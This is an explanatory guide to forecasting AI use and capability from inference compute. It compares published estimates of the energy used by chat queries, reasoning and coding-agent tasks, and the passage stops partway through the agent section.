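# Forecasting AI deployment and capability from inference compute

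## What inference compute is and what a forecaster can read from it

Inference compute is the computing power that companies use to run AI models, as opposed to training them. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit a large body of data. Inference is every later use of the model, from one chatbot reply to a week of automated programming. A single use takes little computing, but Koomey and Masanet point out in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that inference goes on continuously. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent top model takes around 10²⁶ calculations and a typical chatbot response roughly 10¹⁴. A trillion responses therefore take about as much computing as one training run, and a service that answered three billion messages a day would reach that total in about eleven months.

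People who forecast inference compute usually want to predict both how many people and firms will use AI, and for how much of their work, and what AI will be able to do. Compute affects capability because a model can often solve a harder problem by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Predicting use and capability from compute is difficult because an hour of a chip's time can go to serving a new customer or to longer reasoning for an existing one.

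### From a question to an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is three to four characters of English, or about three quarters of a word (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). A model produces an answer in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input at once and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache (for "keys and values"). In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, reading from that cache for each new token.

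Different parts of the hardware limit the two stages. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can calculate. Decode needs little arithmetic per token, but the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at every step, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the speed at which data can move between memory and processor. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can move 576 terabytes a second, so loading the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds per decode step. With one user, each step produces one token, but with a hundred users the rack still loads the parameters only once, reads a hundred small caches as well, and produces a hundred tokens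 in about 0.92 milliseconds.

This is batching, and because of it, the energy a model uses per answer depends on how many other people's requests share the step. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, the gain runs out at around 870 simultaneous users, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra users only slow each other down. Operators therefore trade the speed each user sees against the machine's total output, and a benchmark such as the one in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* reports both. A forecaster needs the speed per user to interpret a figure for tokens per chip.

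Agents add another complication. They are models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools and re-reading their own growing history. Servers keep the cache from the previous step so that they don't have to process that history again. Cached input takes less energy than new input, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, records one analyst who tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy of new input. SemiAnalysis warns that the saving drops sharply when a router sends successive turns of one conversation to different machines. Token totals often include cached input, as the server throughput figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* do, so two services can report the same number of tokens while doing very different amounts of computing.

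### Chips, watts and watt-hours

Because chips differ so much, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

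H100-equivalents count arithmetic and ignore memory bandwidth, which matters a good deal for decode. This is one reason capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Projecting agent tokens from H100-equivalents would have given a figure too low by a factor of almost 1.8 after twelve months.

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, while energy is an amount, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt server that runs for half an hour uses 500 watt-hours. To calculate the energy used by a single request, Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, multiply the server's power in watts by the request's share of its time in seconds, then divide by 3,600 to get watt-hours. If a server draws 7,000 watts and a request's share of its time is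 0.2 seconds, the request uses about 0.39 watt-hours. For whole populations, Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use 24 watt-hours of AI a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A data centre's power figure depends on where the power is measured. IT power is what the computers draw, facility power is what the whole building draws, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Garland and Heneghan treat 1.05 to 1.40 as the plausible range for PUE. At 1.13, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power draws 113 megawatts in total. The AI chips use only part of the IT power. Ostrovsky reports that they use less than half of a data centre's total power and that cooling uses a significant share of the rest. At a PUE of 1.13, however, cooling and power conversion together use under 12% of the total, so most of the non-chip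 power must go to the processors, memory and networking around the chips. On Ostrovsky's figure, chip-only totals, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, therefore need at least doubling before they are compared with the output of power stations.

Utilisation is the average share of maximum output or maximum power that a chip or site reaches. Garland and Heneghan assume that a busy server draws 70% of its rated power and also test 40% and 90%. A machine on standby has an output utilisation of zero but still draws electricity. Bahi cites Google's finding that idle machines account for 10% of the energy of a prompt.

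### Two ways of counting the same tokens

The arithmetic of demand fits on one line:

*inference energy = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token*

This is true by definition, so the difficulty lies in getting the numbers that go into it. Garland and Heneghan calculate the first part for a university as headcount × share of people active each week × messages per active person per week × active weeks. With 20,000 students, 60% of them active, 30 messages a week and 40 weeks, that makes 14.4 million messages a year.

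The most common mistake in estimating total energy use is to multiply the number of requests by a "typical" energy figure, which is generally the median, when a total requires the mean. If nine requests use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 8, the median of 0.2 suggests a total of 2 watt-hours, but the real total is 9.8. In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI requests, the mean is 2.7 times the median. A second mistake is to count only the messages people type, since one message to an agent can set off many calls to the model that the user never sees. Garland and Heneghan calculate that the two mistakes together understate a university's AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 today and about 15 in a scenario of heavy agent use in 2030. The 2030 figure depends on assumed rates of agent activity, because they have no university data to fit, so it is better used as a sign that the understatement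 could grow than as a correction factor.

The factors also depend on one another. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that a longer output spreads a request's fixed energy use over more tokens, so energy per token can fall while energy per request rises. For example, one task might use 1,000 tokens at 2 joules each and another 9,000 tokens at 1 joule each. Multiplying the average length (5,000 tokens) by the simple average energy per token (1.5 joules) gives 7,500 joules per task, but the true average is 5,500. Defining energy per token as total energy divided by total tokens avoids this error because it weights each task by its token count.

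Supply has its own version:

*tokens served = installed chips × tokens per chip × utilisation × share used for inference*

A million chips that can each produce 5,000 tokens a second, running at half their maximum output with 60% of them on inference, serve 1.5 billion tokens a second. The calculation has to include the inference share because developers use the same kinds of chips for research and training, and Epoch AI's estimates of each leading developer's computing capacity combine all three uses. Litowitz and colleagues instead divide the electricity available to AI by the energy used per token, assuming that all the electricity goes to inference. They add that training takes 30–40% of it in practice, which reduces the token count proportionally.

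Demand-side and supply-side estimates of tokens served have to agree, so a forecaster can easily check one against the other. If the demand side comes to 5 billion tokens a second and the supply side to 1.5 billion, one of the inputs may be wrong. Or customers may want more tokens than they can get, in which case the demand-side estimate measures token demand, the number of tokens people would buy at a given price and quality.

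### One total, three causes

Imagine a service with 100 million users who each set it ten tasks a day. Its energy use then triples, for one of three reasons. (The numbers are round and invented.)

| Case | Users | Tokens per task | Wh per token | Tokens per day | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 trillion | 1 GWh |
| More users | 300 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 trillion | 3 GWh |
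| Longer reasoning | 100 million | 3,000 | 0.001 | 3 trillion | 3 GWh |
| Larger model | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.003 | 1 trillion | 3 GWh |

Average power rises from 42 to 125 megawatts in all three cases, but the forecasts differ. If there are more users, AI has spread but is no more capable. If the reasoning is longer or the model is larger, the same people get answers that take three times the energy and may be much better. A forecaster who also knows the number of tokens can identify the larger-model case, and one who knows the number of tasks as well can distinguish all three.

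Real cases are messier because efficiency improves at the same time. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, while newer uses such as video, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more than a simple text query. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If every task had become ten times cheaper, that would mean fifteen times as many tasks. If people had moved to heavier tasks, it could mean hardly any more tasks at all. (Some of the 50% is training, too.)

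The same reasoning works for growth rates. Write *C* for the computing used on inference in a year, *N* for the number of tasks and *c* for the computing per task, so that *C = N × c*. Dividing one year by the year before gives

*C₁/C₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (c₁/c₀)*

or, in words, growth in capacity = growth in the number of tasks × growth in computing per task. This holds for installed capacity as long as utilisation and the share used for inference stay put; if they move, they come in as two more ratios. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to serve a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year. If computing per task doubles, there is room for 1.7 times as many tasks. If it grows fivefold, the number of tasks has to fall by about a third. And if the number of tasks grows tenfold, which is roughly the pace of Epoch AI's stand-ins for token demand, the chips can keep up only if computing per task drops to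 about a third of what it was, for instance because people switch to smaller models.

Forecasters commonly make two mistakes here. One is adding growth rates that should be compounded. If the number of tasks grows 50% and the computing per task grows 50%, total computing grows 125%. The other is using the number of chips sold in a quarter, which many headlines report, in place of the stock of chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed grew 2.7-fold over the year before. The same estimates can be used to separate out gains in hardware efficiency. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in each of 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so computing per watt rose by about a third each year.

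### Which signals come early

Economists call a statistic leading if it changes direction before the outcome they are tracking, coincident if it changes at the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. Here the outcome is the amount of inference that takes place.

Construction permits give the most advance notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permit records, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a permit gives roughly one to two years' notice. Epoch AI has called such tracking a source of "early, concrete signals" of growing capacity, but the signals are noisy. The IEA cautions that developers will not complete every project in the pipeline, and finds that only around a fifth of the planned on-site gas plants for American data centres have reached land clearing or construction. Operators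 also tend to request a larger grid connection than they need at first and increase their use over time, so the megawatts on an application can overstate the load for years.

Chip orders give less advance notice, roughly the time it takes to make, deliver and install the hardware, but a company that has paid for chips has a strong reason to switch them on. However, outsiders mostly see sales in company accounts, which arrive late. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips before its accounts showed any revenue from them.

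Neither of these early signals helps a forecaster estimate how computing will be split between running more tasks and using more on each task, because companies and their customers decide that only once the chips are running. Estimating the split requires a signal measured while the chips are in use. The best one is tokens served, ideally reported with the number of users or tasks and with cached input listed separately.

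Electricity bills and national electricity statistics are the last evidence of inference compute to arrive. Data centres use power as they generate tokens, but the bills come later and the statistics later still. Both also combine inference with training and ordinary cloud computing, so they are useful mainly for checking old forecasts. The IEA reported in 2026 that electricity demand from data centres of all kinds rose 17% in 2025, in line with its projection.

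## Estimating the energy of an ordinary chat query

An ordinary chat query is one typed message and one written answer of a few hundred tokens, from a model that replies without reasoning at length. Published estimates of its energy use range from 0.24 to about 3 watt-hours. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that range corresponds to an average power draw of 10 to 125 megawatts. The low estimates have much better support, but they measure different things, and none can be multiplied by a query count without adjustment.

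Analysts estimate the energy of a chat query in four ways. They divide a whole fleet's energy use by the number of queries it handles, calculate from the speed and power draw of one server, measure energy use directly on the provider's machines, or infer it from how quickly a public service responds.

### Dividing a fleet's power by its queries

The best-known figure, about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, comes from a 2023 article in *Joule* by Alex de Vries. He took SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, assumed they ran at maximum power, and divided their energy use by the number of queries. The result was 2.9 watt-hours, which newspapers often reported as ten times the energy of a Google search.

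This method divides the fleet's daily energy use by the number of queries it serves each day. If both numbers are right, the result is a mean rather than a median, and it includes the energy used by idle machines. In 2023, nobody outside OpenAI knew either number, and any error in the size of the fleet changes the estimate in proportion. At a billion queries a day, a fleet drawing 12.5 megawatts uses 0.3 watt-hours per query, while one drawing 125 megawatts uses 3 watt-hours.

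The fleet estimate also rested on a guess about query length. Epoch AI points out that SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens for every query. The average answer in a large collection of chatbot conversations is under 270 tokens, far shorter than the assumed 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words.

### Building up from tokens and server power

In February 2025, Epoch AI published its own estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. It assumes that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters to write each token, at two calculations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ calculations. An H100 chip running at its peak rate would do these in 0.1 seconds. Chips doing inference spend much of their time waiting for memory, so Epoch AI assumes 10% of the peak rate, which raises the time to one second. An H100 and its share of the server and the building use up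 to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumes 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, this comes to 0.29 watt-hours.

At de Vries's 800 watts per chip, 2.9 watt-hours is 13 seconds of chip time, compared with one second in Epoch AI's estimate. De Vries's figure assumes a longer answer, which explains a factor of 4, and a larger model, which explains a factor of 1.75. That leaves a factor of a bit less than 2 for the older chip (Nvidia's A100) and the long input. The gap in energy is smaller than the gap in chip time because Epoch AI's power per chip includes the building's overhead, while the 800 watts cover only the server.

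The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that chips run at 10% of peak performance. Epoch AI supports it with market prices. At a rental rate of $2 an hour, H100s running at peak could generate a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for 22 cents. Companies that host the model charged $3.50 on average, 16 times as much. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak and a chat query would take 0.47 watt-hours. If they made a profit, their chips were running closer to peak and a query would take less energy. Epoch AI says that other reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

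Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, avoid guessing how hard the chips work. They start from benchmarks of how many tokens a busy server writes per second, for all its users together. All the researchers work at Microsoft, and *Joule* has since published the study. Their formula, leaving out a term for future efficiency gains, is

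*energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)*

where the 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. Here is the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B on a server with eight H100s:

1. The server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. Busy inference servers run at about 70% of their maximum, which is 7.14 kilowatts.
2. In one published benchmark, with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per request, the server writes 2,050 tokens a second. An answer of 300 tokens takes up 300 ÷ 2,050 = 0.146 seconds of its time.
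3. Multiplying 7.14 kilowatts by 0.146 seconds gives 1.04 kilojoules, or 0.29 watt-hours.
4. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 0.35 watt-hours.

The next table changes one input at a time. The power and PUE values are the ends of the ranges that Oviedo and colleagues use, and the speeds come from the benchmarks they collected.

| Input changed | From | To | Wh per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.35 |
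| PUE | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| Server power, share of maximum | 70% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Server power, share of maximum | 70% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Speed, from Nvidia's own benchmark of the same model | 2,050 tokens/s | 3,662 tokens/s | 0.19 |
| Model, to one with 253 billion parameters | 2,050 tokens/s | 5,200 tokens/s | 0.14 |
| Input, from 500 to 5,000 tokens | 2,050 tokens/s | 480 tokens/s | 1.49 |
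| Answer length | 300 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 5.8 |

An error in the PUE changes the energy estimate by about 15%, while an error in the token counts can change it by a factor of ten or more. The two benchmarks of the same model at the same request lengths differ by a factor of 1.8, which roughly shows how much the serving software and its settings matter.

The calculation slightly underestimates the energy used by short answers. The benchmark's answers were 2,000 tokens long, so the work of reading each prompt was spread over many output tokens. With 300-token answers, the server spends a larger share of its time reading prompts and writes fewer tokens per second. Oviedo and colleagues therefore fit a curve of speed against input and output length. Their median estimate for this model is 0.39 watt-hours per query, which implies roughly 1,800 tokens per second.

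To get a range of estimates, they draw 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, with the input fixed at 500 tokens. Answer lengths have a median of 300 tokens, and half fall between 129 and 618. The median energy is 0.31 watt-hours per query across three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which they consider a reasonable stand-in for the models behind commercial chatbots. The middle half of the results falls between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. When they raise the median answer to 5,000 tokens, a length typical of reasoning models, the median energy rises 13-fold to 3.91 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results falls between 2.15 and 7.05.

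Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high. They base this on a few comparisons. The IEA put DeepSeek-R1 at about 2.25 watt-hours per query, against their estimate of 0.63, and Mixtral 8x22B at 1.25, against 0.06. The AI Energy Score benchmark measured 1.01 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, against 0.09. The higher figures describe servers without the batching that a commercial service uses. They may be accurate for a university running a model for a handful of people, but they are wrong for ChatGPT. The criticism doesn't apply to the estimates between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours that other groups have published since early 2025, which Oviedo and colleagues cite as agreeing with their own.

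Their long-answer figure is probably too low because the benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens and they assume constant speed beyond that. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) explain in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* that speed should fall because the KV cache grows with every token, so later tokens use more energy. The same effect makes agent sessions, with their long histories, use far more energy than chat.

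Chat queries also use more energy when the input is long. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 watt-hours for a query with a 10,000-token document attached and almost 40 with a 100,000-token one. It assumes the simplest form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. In that form, computation grows with the square of the input's length. Google's models accept inputs of a million tokens or more, so more efficient methods almost certainly exist, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which ones the company uses.

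### Reading the operator's own meters

A company that runs a chatbot can measure energy use that outsiders have to estimate from assumptions. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy per prompt of Google's Gemini app. They listed every model behind the app, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and matched the models to machines. They recorded the power at each machine's supply unit while the machine was assigned to the job, whether busy or idle, then added the building's overhead and divided by the number of prompts.

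The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for idle machines, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours. This narrower count is closer to what most benchmarks measure, so a benchmark result and an operator's figure can differ by a factor of 2.4 even when both are correct.

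Nobody outside Google can repeat the measurement, and the published account omits much of what a forecaster needs, including the length of a typical prompt or answer and the models that handled them. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the account also lacks a precise definition of a prompt. The figure covers only text prompts and excludes images, video, training, external networks and the user's device.

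Google also uses "median" in an unusual way. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts by energy. Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each and a large one answers 40% at 3 watt-hours each. Google's method gives 0.2 watt-hours, while the mean is 1.32. If the small model's share fell to 49%, the reported figure would jump to 3, but the mean would rise only to 1.63.

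Google also reported a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. The company attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. Some of the factor of 23 may come from sending the median prompt to a smaller model, which saves energy without making any given model more efficient. Forecasters therefore shouldn't project the 33-fold fall forward as a rate of hardware or software progress.

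### Company figures with other boundaries, or none

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say whether OpenAI had measured or calculated the figure, which model it referred to, or whether it included idle machines and cooling. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a number to compare with estimates but found that many details were missing. If "average" means the mean, this is the most useful figure any company has given, because it can be multiplied by ChatGPT's 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025 to give a total of 35 megawatts. If it means a typical query, the true total could easily be two or three times that.

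The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, with the French environment agency and a consulting firm. It reported that a 400-token answer causes 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent emissions and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Elsworth and colleagues summarise the assessment but give no energy figure from it, and the emissions can't be reliably converted into electricity use because the result depends on the carbon intensity assumed for the grid. At 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, a value researchers have used for France's mostly nuclear supply, 1.14 grams corresponds to 20 watt-hours. At the 345 grams per kilowatt-hour that Google reports for the grids it used in 2024, it corresponds to 3.3 watt-hours. A life-cycle total can also include emissions from making the hardware, as well as from electricity use.

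Companies have published few new figures in 2026. In February Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the major laboratories still would not fully quantify their energy use. He called Mistral's report the best data so far, even though it did not separate training from inference. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no figure per prompt, and the company's web page on its operations still gives the comparison that ends in May 2025. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), updated in June 2026, says that energy benchmarks for its proprietary models "aren't yet published" and cites Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours instead. OpenAI's page therefore doesn't independently support that estimate, which Epoch AI based on a guess about the size of OpenAI's model. At the end of October, Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient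 AI Data Centre* (2026) still put the energy use of a chatbot answer at 0.34, 0.24 or 0.3 watt-hours, all figures from 2025.

### Working back from response speed

When the owner of a closed model publishes nothing about its energy use, outsiders can estimate it from how fast the service answers. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for 30 models. It calculates the total time per request from the wait before the first token and the speed of the tokens after it, then multiplies that time by the power attributed to one request and by the PUE.

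To estimate the power draw, they had to infer the hardware. They assumed that large models ran on eight chips and smaller ones on fewer, and they inferred the chip generation from speed. GPT-4o mini was slower than the larger GPT-4o, and Microsoft's version of it ran 47% faster than OpenAI's. They concluded that OpenAI was serving GPT-4o mini on older A100s, and that it therefore used about as much energy as GPT-4o despite its smaller size. They also assumed that eight requests share a server, because the first token usually arrives within a second, which is consistent with batches of 4 to 16.

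For a short GPT-4o query, with 100 tokens in and 300 out, they estimate 0.42 watt-hours, not far from the other methods' estimates. But their figure for a short query to Llama 3.1 405B is 1.99 watt-hours, five times Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.39. For their longest prompts, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out, they estimate 34 watt-hours for DeepSeek-R1 and 39 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

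The assumed batch size explains most of the Llama gap. With eight requests sharing a server, each accounts for about 650 watts. At that power, a request that uses 1.99 watt-hours lasts about ten seconds, enough to generate 300 tokens at 30 a second. Eight such requests produce about 250 tokens a second for the whole server, while the slower of the two benchmarks in the worked calculation reached 2,050. It is hard to infer the batch size from the speed one user sees. Jegham and colleagues tested the effect of batch size for GPT-4o and found that going from a batch of 4 to 8 cut the energy per query by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cut it by another 43%. They acknowledge that a company as busy as OpenAI can run larger batches than its smaller competitors.

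The reasoning figures have a second cause. DeepSeek-R1 takes 24 watt-hours in their table even for the short query, so most of its energy has nothing to do with the length of the visible answer. The likeliest explanation is the long wait while the model writes out its reasoning, which the method charges at full power. That is a real cost, and Oviedo and colleagues count it too, as extra output tokens: their median for DeepSeek-R1 is 10.6 watt-hours at 5,000 tokens. The ratios between ordinary and reasoning queries agree better than the absolute values. Jegham and colleagues have o3 using 17 to 22 times as much as GPT-4o on prompts of the same length, against a factor of 13 for long answers in Oviedo and colleagues' study. (For DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary models the ratio is only 2 to 7.)

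Several groups have since tried to replace the assumed batch with measurements. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, compared time-based estimates with energy readings from models on their own machines, and report that timing can identify which chip a service uses. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes how to find the local set-up whose timing best matches the public service and use its measured energy as the estimate, which still depends on the power draw of the set-up chosen. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* draws on more than 2,400 test runs on known hardware. It matches closed models to the open ones that behave most like them and estimates a range. Its default PUE is 1.45, an average for American data centres, while Google reports 1.09 for its own. Using 1.45 instead of 1.09 raises the estimated energy of a query by a third.

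### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Wh | What kind of figure | Answer length (tokens) | Chips | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 2.9 | mean | 2,000 | A100 | servers at full power |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | one typical case | 500 | H100 | servers and building |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | median | 300 (median) | H100 | servers and building |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | average of the middle model | not stated | Google's fleet | servers, idle machines, building |
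| Altman | 0.34 | "average" | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 | mean | 300 | H100 or H200, inferred | share of a server, building |

The four figures around 0.3 watt-hours aren't fully independent. Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues both take their 70% power figure from the same Microsoft research. They also assume answers of different lengths, and at 300 tokens Epoch AI's method would give 0.18 watt-hours. A fairer estimate for a short text answer from a large 2025 model on a busy service is between 0.1 and 0.6 watt-hours.

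Differences in what the figures cover are the easiest to correct. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 405B, counting only the AI chips. Google's fleet uses 1.72 times as much energy in total as its AI chips use alone. Multiplying by that ratio gives 0.36 watt-hours, close to the 0.39 that Oviedo and colleagues calculate with the whole server and building included.

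Converting between generations of hardware is harder. The same benchmark measured 7.45 watt-hours for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Oviedo and colleagues multiply this by 2.8, because a B200 generates 2.8 times as many tokens per second as an H100, and compare the result, 20.9 watt-hours, with their own figure of 10.6. But a B200 also draws more power, so its gain in tokens per watt is smaller. They estimate elsewhere that newer hardware improves tokens per watt by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, which would give a converted figure of 11 to 19 watt-hours.

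The age of an estimate matters as much as any of this. Oviedo and colleagues think that better chips, better serving software and more efficient models, all in use or close to it, could together cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold. A figure from 2025 is a poor guide to the energy needed for the same answer today, and people may now be asking for different kinds of answers.

### Checking a figure before using it

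A forecaster who comes across a per-query figure can test it with these questions:

1. When was the query answered, and by which model? Without a date, a figure is close to useless.
2. What counts as a query? It may be one message, one call to a model or a whole session, and it may leave out images.
3. How many tokens went in and came out, including reasoning that the user never sees? If the answer length is known, the energy can be rescaled roughly in proportion.
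4. What does the energy include? If only the AI chips, multiply by about 1.7.
5. How many requests shared the server? A test with one request at a time can overstate a busy service by a factor of ten or more.
6. Did somebody measure it, or calculate it, or copy it? Follow the citation to the end. Many roads lead back to the same estimate.
7. Is it a median, a mean or a maximum? Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, sets Google's 0.24 watt-hours beside an outside estimate of "as much as" 40 for OpenAI's GPT-5. One is a middle value and the other an upper limit, so the 167-fold gap says little about the two companies.

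The choice between mean and median matters most for a forecast of total demand. Google's researchers chose the median because a small share of prompts, either very long or sent to little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and makes the mean unstable. The median is a good choice for describing a typical user's prompt, but estimating total energy use requires the mean. The Decoder, a news site, made a related complaint that Google's headline figure for a single low-energy prompt draws attention away from the billions that people send.

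Multiplying Oviedo and colleagues' median of 0.31 watt-hours by a billion queries a day gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours a day, less than half the 0.73 gigawatt-hours in their simulation. The simulation gives a higher total because it includes the queries that use more energy than the median, then multiplies the sum by 1.31 to account for networking, spare machines and daily changes in traffic. If one query in ten needs a long answer, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the long queries use about 60% of it. The median rises only a little, because the median query is still an ordinary one.

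Jegham and colleagues use a more workable method in their projection for GPT-4o. They assume that 80% of queries are short and 20% medium-length, then add up the energy used by the two groups. Their annual totals work out to 0.51 to 0.60 watt-hours per query, well above the 0.42 for a short one. Even a rough split like this, with a separate group added for reasoning and long documents, is a better input than any single typical prompt because the forecaster can adjust the shares as usage changes.

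## Estimating the energy of reasoning and agent tasks

In a chat, energy per query covers the whole exchange, but an agent may make dozens of calls to the model for one message, each with a long context to re-read. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares records from several live services. Sessions in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, average 2.3 requests, each with about 1,400 tokens of context. Sessions in TraceLab, which covers eight months of work with coding agents, average 83 requests with about 154,000 tokens each. The pattern is similar in 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. (SemiAnalysis left out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so short jobs are missing.)

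The energy of one such call says little about the energy of the job. A better unit is energy per completed task:

*energy per completed task = energy of all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed*

The energy of all attempts covers every model call, including those made by subagents (helpers that an agent starts, each with its own context) and those in failed attempts. Energy per completed task works best as a unit when somebody can check the result, such as a software fix that has to pass tests. For open-ended work, the forecaster has to state a definition of "completed".

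### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models are the simpler case, because they still make one call per question. Oviedo and colleagues had already estimated that very long answers take about 13 times the energy of ordinary ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Where Does the Energy Go?*. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips, and measured the power used by the chips, the processors and the whole server. They gave it problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and easier ones from MATH-500, with its "thinking" mode on and off.

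| Problems | Thinking | Tokens per problem | Wh per problem | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | on | 10,506 | 87 | 29.8 |
| AIME | off | 5,991 | 49.5 | 29.8 |
| MATH-500 | on | 1,800 | 14.9 | 29.8 |
| MATH-500 | off | 1,488 | 12.3 | 29.7 |

Thinking mode raised the number of tokens per problem by 75% on AIME and 21% on MATH-500, while energy per token changed by less than 1%. Problem difficulty mattered more than the mode. With thinking on, the model used almost six times as many tokens on an AIME problem as on a MATH-500 problem, and even with thinking off it wrote about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem. Token counts are therefore a better basis for forecasting energy use than a division into "reasoning" and "ordinary" queries, which misses much of the variation.

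By contrast, the formula that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues call the SIMPLE law predicts that energy per token rises in long outputs. It predicts that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses 25 times as much energy to write 11,896 tokens as to write 2,048, although the text is only 5.8 times as long. The measurements behind the formula stop at 4,096 output tokens, so the steepest part of this rise is extrapolation. The two results are compatible because they come from different serving conditions. Luo and colleagues ran one problem at a time, so the chips loaded all 54 gigabytes of the model's parameters for every token, and the growing cache added little energy. The SIMPLE measurements come from servers handling up to 1,024 requests at once. Those requests share the loading of the parameters, so each request's own cache accounts for more of its energy. On a busy service, energy should therefore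 rise at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, and faster when the reasoning is very long.

### A coding agent with a server to itself

Luo and colleagues also gave the same model 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and ran them one after another. A task used 2,989 kilojoules on average, or 830 watt-hours, about 2,800 times the 0.3 watt-hours of an ordinary chat answer. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, so each task occupied it for about 35 minutes.

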